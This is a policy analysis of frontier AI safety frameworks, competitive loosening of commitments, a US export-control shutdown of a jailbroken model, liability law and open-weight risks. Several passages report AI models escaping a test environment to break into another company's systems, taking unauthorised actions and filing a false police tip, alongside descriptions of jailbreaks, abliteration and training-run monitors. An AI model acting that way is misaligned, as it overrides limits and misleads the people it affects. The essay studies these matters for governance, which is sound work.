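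*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other.

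These scores measure what companies promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it often remains unclear whether companies keep those promises. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised outside reviews of their compliance. However, Anthropic's yearly review checks whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the result was safe. A reviewer could confirm that the right people had received a report on a safeguard without learning that the safeguard was easy to break.

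### Rules that depend on competitors

Three leading companies have written their competitors' behaviour into their safety frameworks.

| Framework | What it allows if competitors are less careful | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Loosen its own restrictions | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Lower its safeguards if a competitor is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Must also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate |
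| OpenAI, 2025 | Adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Go ahead without some of the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | Must keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons |
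| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Count other models' weak safeguards as a reason to accept the risk of a release | One consideration among several |

Anthropic made the biggest change. In February 2026 it dropped what it had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment had implied that it would pause if necessary. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

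Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give another reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Williams and Freund think honesty about such constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but they worry that others will use the change as an excuse to promise less. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with honesty but concludes that it has basically given up on hard commitments.

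The new policy still contains some promises to delay. Anthropic would hold back a "highly capable" model until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, provided it had a clear lead over its competitors. It would also wait if all its competitors had strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them. The second promise resembles the middle case of the race, in which a company is careful if it expects others to be.

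But "highly capable" here refers only to models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. A model that excelled only at hacking banks would not qualify. According to Williams and Freund, the 2026 revision also removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as an ability under assessment. The promises to delay therefore offer little protection against misuse that criminals already engage in, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

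Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) justifies its own clause on the grounds that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, because a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. But if two companies both follow this logic, each has little incentive to strengthen its safeguards first, since criminals could still use the other's model, and each could cite the other's weak filters indefinitely to justify its own.

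OpenAI's clause has firmer limits, since the company must publicly announce any adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, and said the same revision had changed disinformation tests from mandatory to voluntary.

A competitor's weak safeguards do not always lead a company to relax its own. Anthropic tightened its filters in June, although both it and OpenAI could have cited the weaker protection of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reason to relax theirs. Because Anthropic acted partly under government pressure, this is better evidence that companies can keep their safeguards despite competition than that they will do so unprompted.

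Companies can also weaken a framework by changing its wording. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A promise to immediately notify the police became a statement that the company may notify them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of its safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and merged two cyber thresholds into a vaguer one. It gave no clear public reason for these changes.

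Some revisions strengthen safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's April 2026 version, found that the company had begun to track some risks earlier and had raised its security standard for models open to misuse.

### Delays and lapses

In August 2026 a written commitment led OpenAI to slow work on an upcoming model, Astra, because of possible misuse. The company found that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, which required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing its own model over such concerns. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

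OpenAI had meanwhile announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. That may well be true, but a company can also escape a commitment that has become expensive by rewriting it. Outsiders will be able to judge whether OpenAI is doing this by checking whether the new version still requires it to stop when a model reaches the highest level.

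Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training.

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. This is probably partly because Anthropic could still make progress through smaller-scale research and other developers did not stop. The estimate covers the effect on the frontier, but not what Anthropic's security staff could accomplish in six weeks. The pause in releases matters more for misuse,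 because it keeps a new model away from criminals until the filters are better, but it also loses the company sales.

The companies' best-known lapses in 2026 were mostly failures to control their own models. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company had not been running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do.

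OpenAI responded by pausing training for about two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold. It now requires closer monitoring for its most capable training runs. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation. On a fixed number of chips, a 100-day run would take about 120 days, so a competitor that skipped the monitoring would finish about 20 days sooner.

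Nolan reports that Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks after its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during an AISI test. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, which made delays expensive but also made a reputation for safety more valuable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions".

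Anthropic was slower to deal with another incident in July. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It also suspended live internet access for its internal tests. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

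The break-in and the tip are evidence about whether companies watch their own systems and promptly tell others when something goes wrong, though neither was misuse, because nobody had asked for them. A company that misses such behaviour in its own tests may also miss a criminal among millions of customers. But companies usually use different staff and tools to monitor tests and customers, and Anthropic's published cases show that it catches many criminals.

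### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, sees a different commercial motive in the leading companies' calls for stricter safety. He argues that these calls could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Economists call this regulatory capture, where an industry or its largest firms get rules that serve their own interests. David Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

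The charge is plausible because compliance has fixed costs. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. The large company might gain more from losing a competitor than it spends on compliance.

The usual response is to exempt small developers, as California largely does. Anthropic also says regulators should try to spare them unnecessary burdens. Such exemptions weaken the charge considerably, but a company that outgrew them would still have to follow standards its larger competitors might have helped write. Gomez of Cohere also has an interest, since his company's framework scored lowest of the 12.

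A rule can serve both the public and the leading companies, so a company's support for it is weak evidence of the company's motives. OpenAI reportedly backs the FRONTIER Act, which would put licensed examiners inside the largest developers, including OpenAI. Its support is hard to explain as simply an attempt to burden smaller firms. But OpenAI may also expect that opposing the act would lead to stricter rules.

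Agreements between companies carry a greater risk of protecting the leaders. In the race, both companies would earn more if they agreed to wait. But an agreement between rivals to hold back products is suspect under competition law, because they could use safety as a cover for raising prices. InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned that a joint slowdown might break US law. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks none is necessary. If a government set or approved the terms, it could help ensure that companies were delaying dangerous releases and not just protecting their profits.

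### Who can make a company pay

Lawsuits are one way to make weak safeguards expensive enough to change companies' incentives in the race. Shavell's conditions suggest that liability works best when victims can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it. In the United States, a victim of misuse would usually have to sue for negligence or claim that the model was a defective product. The victim would need to show that weak safeguards contributed to the harm, and the developer might respond that the criminal was the real cause.

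People who suffer physical injuries have the strongest claims against developers. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting will test how far a developer's duty extends when the developer knew something about a dangerous user. Victims of fraud and data theft have weaker claims, because American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the victim and the defendant had no prior relationship. Such losses are the most common result of the crimes that the companies report.

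European law is becoming more favourable to some victims. From 9 December 2026, EU countries have to apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, or damage to private property or data, do not have to prove that the maker was careless, and a criminal's involvement does not by itself reduce the maker's liability. But victims must still prove that the safeguards were defective and that the defect caused the harm, and a business cannot use the directive to recover its own losses.

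Only California's attorney general can seek fines under the state's frontier AI law, and victims cannot enforce it. The fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue makes in under an hour. The law covers a developer's failure to follow its own published framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* considers it unclear what would count as a violation.

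Companies have also separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a compliance framework distinct from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices align with Californian and European rules. OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A company that broke only its voluntary policy might therefore avoid a fine under the Californian law.

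The Federal Trade Commission could still act if a company misled consumers about its voluntary policies. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena does not mean that the commission has found a violation.

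The commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. The unfairness test might cover weak safeguards even if a company had promised nothing, but the commission would have to show that the harm fell on consumers.

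The US Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company the first time it deceives consumers about its safeguards. It can obtain an order that tells the company what to do, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. A similar order could make an AI company's promises about safeguards binding for years.

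Penalizing companies for misleading people about their safeguards gives their lawyers a reason to remove specific promises that outsiders could check. The more precisely a company describes its safeguards, the easier it is to prove that it misled people about them. A company that writes only that it "may consider" a pause is much safer from a charge of deception. Laws that require specific safeguards or a minimum level of detail would reduce the incentive to be vague.

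## What happened when the US government stepped in

Binding rules on safeguards are useful only if officials enforce them sensibly. Between May and July 2026, the US government cancelled a voluntary testing scheme and then forced two frontier models offline. These events are the most direct evidence so far of how well a government intervenes.

### A cancelled signing and a voluntary order

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next day. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had phoned the president that morning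 and passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Other Trump supporters wanted more regulation. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for compulsory tests.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise its response to the first serious AI threat under political pressure.

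Trump signed a similar order on 2 June, but Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that the government's early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a secret benchmark of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

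The order as written has gaps. Its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but helpful with pathogens would escape review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

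Section 3(c) also limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws, so the government had not ruled out using those laws against a model. When Anthropic released its next models a week later, the benchmark and the voluntary framework were not yet due, because agencies had until 1 August to design them.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

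Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners. The US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had approved the model's deployment.

Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told him the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

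On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at the company who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not explain. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence for any foreign national, anywhere in the world, to use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

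The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem. They had to wait two weeks for an exemption. In a second letter on 26 June, the Commerce Department gave those employees and a list of approved organisations access to Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, but kept the controls on Fable 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access on 1 July.

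### "Picking the customers"

OpenAI's experience was less abrupt. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before releasing the model to around 20 companies on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it was limiting the release at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had also approved each company's participation. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

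Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", according to CNA, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and others.

Somebody has to choose the customers in any limited release. Anthropic chose them itself when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, but a company may favour large customers and business partners over a small water utility. Government officials may also know which utilities foreign spies have been probing. But early access is valuable, and a government could use it to reward its friends. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found that roughly 100 organisations had access by August and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy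 worries that researchers and small firms will never have the standing to negotiate for a place. A published rule would answer much of Altman's objection. For example, any hospital, bank or power company that met stated security conditions could qualify, and the developer could check whether applicants met them.

### Two readings of the Amazon report

Anthropic considered the order a misunderstanding. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, three less capable ones found the same flaws: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese spies whom the government had kept from using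 Fable 5 could already get the same help from Kimi.

On the day of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would stop all new frontier releases.

Officials described a more serious threat and an uncooperative company. Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, he said Amodei refused and the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a similar account in October and said the controls came within two hours of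 the refusal.

CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* found that the abilities in the Amazon report were by all accounts not cutting-edge, but that the report had convinced officials that more dangerous jailbreaks would soon follow. That concern is the best argument for the order, because a small hole in a safeguard can be a sign of larger ones, and Mythos 5, the same model underneath, was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people.

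However, the same reasoning applied to other companies' models. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on them, although FAR.AI later found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. Officials may have had secret evidence that Fable was a special case, but they have not published any.

A short shutdown can still make sense while officials are unsure. In an invented example, they see a 5% chance that a jailbreak gives attackers dangerous new help, which would cause $1 billion of harm a day. Each day without the model costs its users $20 million. The expected harm is:

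5% × $1 billion = $50 million a day

The shutdown is therefore worth its cost at first. If tests then lowered the estimated chance to 1%, the expected harm would fall to $10 million a day, and officials should let the model return. The decisive test was to compare the model with others, which Anthropic said it had already done on 12 June. The government had good reason not to rely on the company's word, but its own testers could probably have repeated the comparison within days, so a 19-day shutdown is much harder to defend than a three-day one.

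The main technical result was the new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also gives programmers more false alarms, and if weaker models can do the same work, it took little away from attackers. Anthropic's promises to the government are probably worth more. It promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised to provide staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since Anthropic had already cooperated with government testers for nearly two years.

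The shutdown also renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI, according to a later Congressional Research Service report summarised by MeriTalk. If those countries switch to models from elsewhere, American officials will have less influence over how people there use AI.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because companies and officials had no common way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. The table applies the four criteria of Anthropic's draft severity scale to the Amazon jailbreak, based on Anthropic's account of the jailbreak.

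| Criterion | Low score | High score | The Amazon jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts significantly | Low, since weaker models matched it |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow set of tasks | Works for many kinds of attack | Low, since it unlocked only routine defensive work |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Perhaps high, since the request was simple |
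| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known | Uncertain, but Amazon found it within days |

The result depends heavily on whether one adds or multiplies the scores. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and the Amazon jailbreak gets 0, 1, 3 and 3. Adding gives 7 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying gives zero. Multiplication seems closer to what Anthropic intends, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does no extra harm, however easy it is to use.

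Measuring a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools would understate a weakness shared by every developer's model. A jailbreak of any one model would score low, although criminals would benefit from the weakness in all of them. The scores also depend on who assigns them, because a developer has an interest in finding that a jailbreak of its own model adds little, while an official who has just ordered a shutdown has an interest in finding that it adds a lot. An outside laboratory or a government testing body would be more credible.

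### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells a company that a particular export requires a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials have used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

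*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the department's power, apparently never used before, to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about such exports. But the letter required a licence for every foreigner in every country, including, for example, a Canadian lawyer who wanted help with a contract.

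It is also unclear whether the user of a chatbot receives an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that officials might try to control:

- The model's trained parameters are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model, so this control would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
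- Dangerous answers, such as working attack code, might count as technology because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled goods. That would justify blocking those answers, but not help with a spreadsheet.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into export law. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export.

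In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked this power. Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible, but says the department would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution, because Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

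On 18 June, members of Congress sent the department a letter questioning its new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but the department has lifted the controls, so the court may find that it has nothing left to decide. That would leave the government free to try the same legal theory again. Michael has said that export controls are an appropriate way to keep uncooperative AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

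The president cannot simply order companies to submit their models for vetting. An executive order can direct government agencies, but it cannot impose new duties on private companies unless Congress has already granted that power. De Mooy finds no law that lets the government demand a model except the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. Officials can still make it risky to refuse, and a developer that knows the government can shut down its product in an afternoon has a strong reason to volunteer for tests.

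### Free speech and political favour

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech. The Cato Institute argues that people build and use AI largely for expression, and that a president could use these unwritten powers against a company whose model seemed "too woke" or biased.

A federal appeals court faced a similar conflict in 1999, when it held that export licensing of encryption code was unconstitutional because the code was speech and officials had almost unlimited discretion over who could publish it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent. It still suggests that an AI licensing law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it had clear criteria and prompt court review.

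How easily the government could defend restrictions on a model's answers would depend largely on their purpose. A rule against answers that contain working attack code, whatever the user's opinions, would be fairly easy to defend as a security measure, but a demand that a model give different answers about politics would be much harder. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress views they dislike. But if officials make such demands in private and the company gives in, the courts might never learn of them.

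Anthropic is already suing over another government decision, so the Cato Institute goes too far when it concludes that companies cannot challenge such decisions in court. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 February he barred military contractors from doing business with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes the two lawsuits that Anthropic filed on 9 March, one of which alleges a violation of its First Amendment rights. A judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, but an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the restrictions.

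This quarrel is the main reason to suspect that politics influenced the June order. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. But OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also faced limits two weeks later, which suggests that officials were genuinely worried about hacking. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access to Anthropic's models. The administration was evidently divided, and the public evidence does not settle why it acted.

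The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* how a president could abuse such a system. Officials could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold up a company's release while they cleared a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but nobody outside the government could rule them out while it published neither its criteria nor its reasons.

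### Worse than a licence?

The Cato Institute opposes licensing, but one of its analysts thinks the informal system may be worse. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, compares that system with drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he considers slow and open to political pressure. Yet the FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and the law gives companies due process and Congress oversight. In June 2026, nobody outside the government knew what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. An informal system is also harder to challenge, because a company that has "agreed" to delay its model has no official refusal to appeal.

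The informal process was quick. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 waited less than two weeks for clearance. The FDA aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about ten months, and a developer that released two models a year would lose far more time to reviews that long. But companies can plan for a review of known length. They couldn't plan for Fable 5 going offline on 12 June, which might have left a hospital's security team without the model in the middle of a repair.

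Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, made a similar comparison. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, he said the Biden administration's proposals had been flawed and overly complex but predictable. He also pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable and Mythos has a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China.

People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs still want Congress to write the rules, including Londoño, Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but objected that the government had not followed such a process. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress override the decision.

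De Mooy proposes five questions that any review process should be able to answer.

| Question | Position in summer 2026 | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need review? | Officials apply a secret benchmark | Public categories and a public screening threshold, with secret test methods |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days, with no rule for delays | A maximum period, then release unless officials invoke a legal power |
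| Who gets early access? | Officials use unpublished criteria | Published criteria |
| How can a developer object? | It can negotiate privately or sue | Written reasons and an appeal |
| What does the public learn? | Very little | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of restrictions |

She cites encryption as a precedent. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls but kept its assessment methods secret. Hacking ability can't be measured by a single number like key length, so a public threshold for AI would be cruder, but a developer would still know before training whether to expect a review.

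The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sacks had helped to stop the May order out of concern that a voluntary review might turn into licensing. Something close to licensing emerged within weeks anyway, without the public rules that a formal licence would have brought.

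### The government's own testers

A statute would also need an agency that can tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. In the United States that job would most naturally fall to CAISI, which received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts its funds nearer $15 million by counting half of a two-year loan, and reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the ratio is about eight to one, based on the $10 million alone. The two estimates agree fairly well:

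$15 million × 6 = $90 million

$10 million × 8 = $80 million

Britain spends $80–90 million a year on testing models that mostly come from American companies. A bill before the House would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also wants more resources for it, because the experts it needs could easily earn more in industry.

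Despite its small budget, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI says developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that its staff can measure what a model can do once someone gets past its protections.

The effect of CAISI's work is harder to see. According to Transformer, Anthropic's report on Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Some of CAISI's work is classified, so the published reports may understate its contribution. AISI's tests have had visible results, such as OpenAI's update to its safeguards after AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Neither body can compel developers to act, so AISI's advantage probably comes from its money, staff and standing within government, where its chief technology officer also advises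 the prime minister on AI.

CAISI had little influence on the decisions made in June. It seems to have tested Fable 5 a few days before the shutdown, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. Anthropic later reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's experts thought well of safeguards that senior officials had treated as a national security threat. The public cannot check this, because in June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

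The centre has since become less independent. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Fall resigned after a few months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention.

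Officials already had expert testers and made little use of them, so more money alone would not have changed what happened on 12 June. Obernolte's bill would write CAISI into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Congress could go further and require officials to obtain CAISI's assessment before they restrict a model, or within a few days of an emergency order, and to publish a summary that reveals no attack methods.

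## Models that neither developer nor government can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order because the model ran only on servers that the company and its partners controlled. Company safeguards, official orders and outside examiners all depend on someone having this control. Nobody has it over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or over a model that thieves have copied. The owner of a model built abroad may be able to withdraw it, but does not have to obey another country's government.

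### What a developer gives up

A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer cannot filter requests or review accounts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, fix weak safeguards, choose who has access or withdraw the model.

A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse, but users can alter its parameters so that it stops refusing and otherwise works much as before. A common method is called abliteration.

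*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article republished by the Irish Times, describes tests of altered models that the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice ran in May 2026. It reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a deadly poison that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors and wrote code to steal credit card details. The tool's creator said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 3's successor, Gemma 4, within 90 minutes of its release. He also said that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

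Google called abliteration a known challenge for all open models. Neither of the tested models was near the frontier by then, and removing refusals does not make a model more capable. The test is therefore good evidence of how easily people can remove these safeguards, but not of how much harm the models could do. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that cost less than $14,000, while removing Llama 3.3's refusals took ten minutes on an ordinary computer.

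Some open models will help with hacking even if nobody alters them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tests that involved building working exploits. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of this later model, from Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

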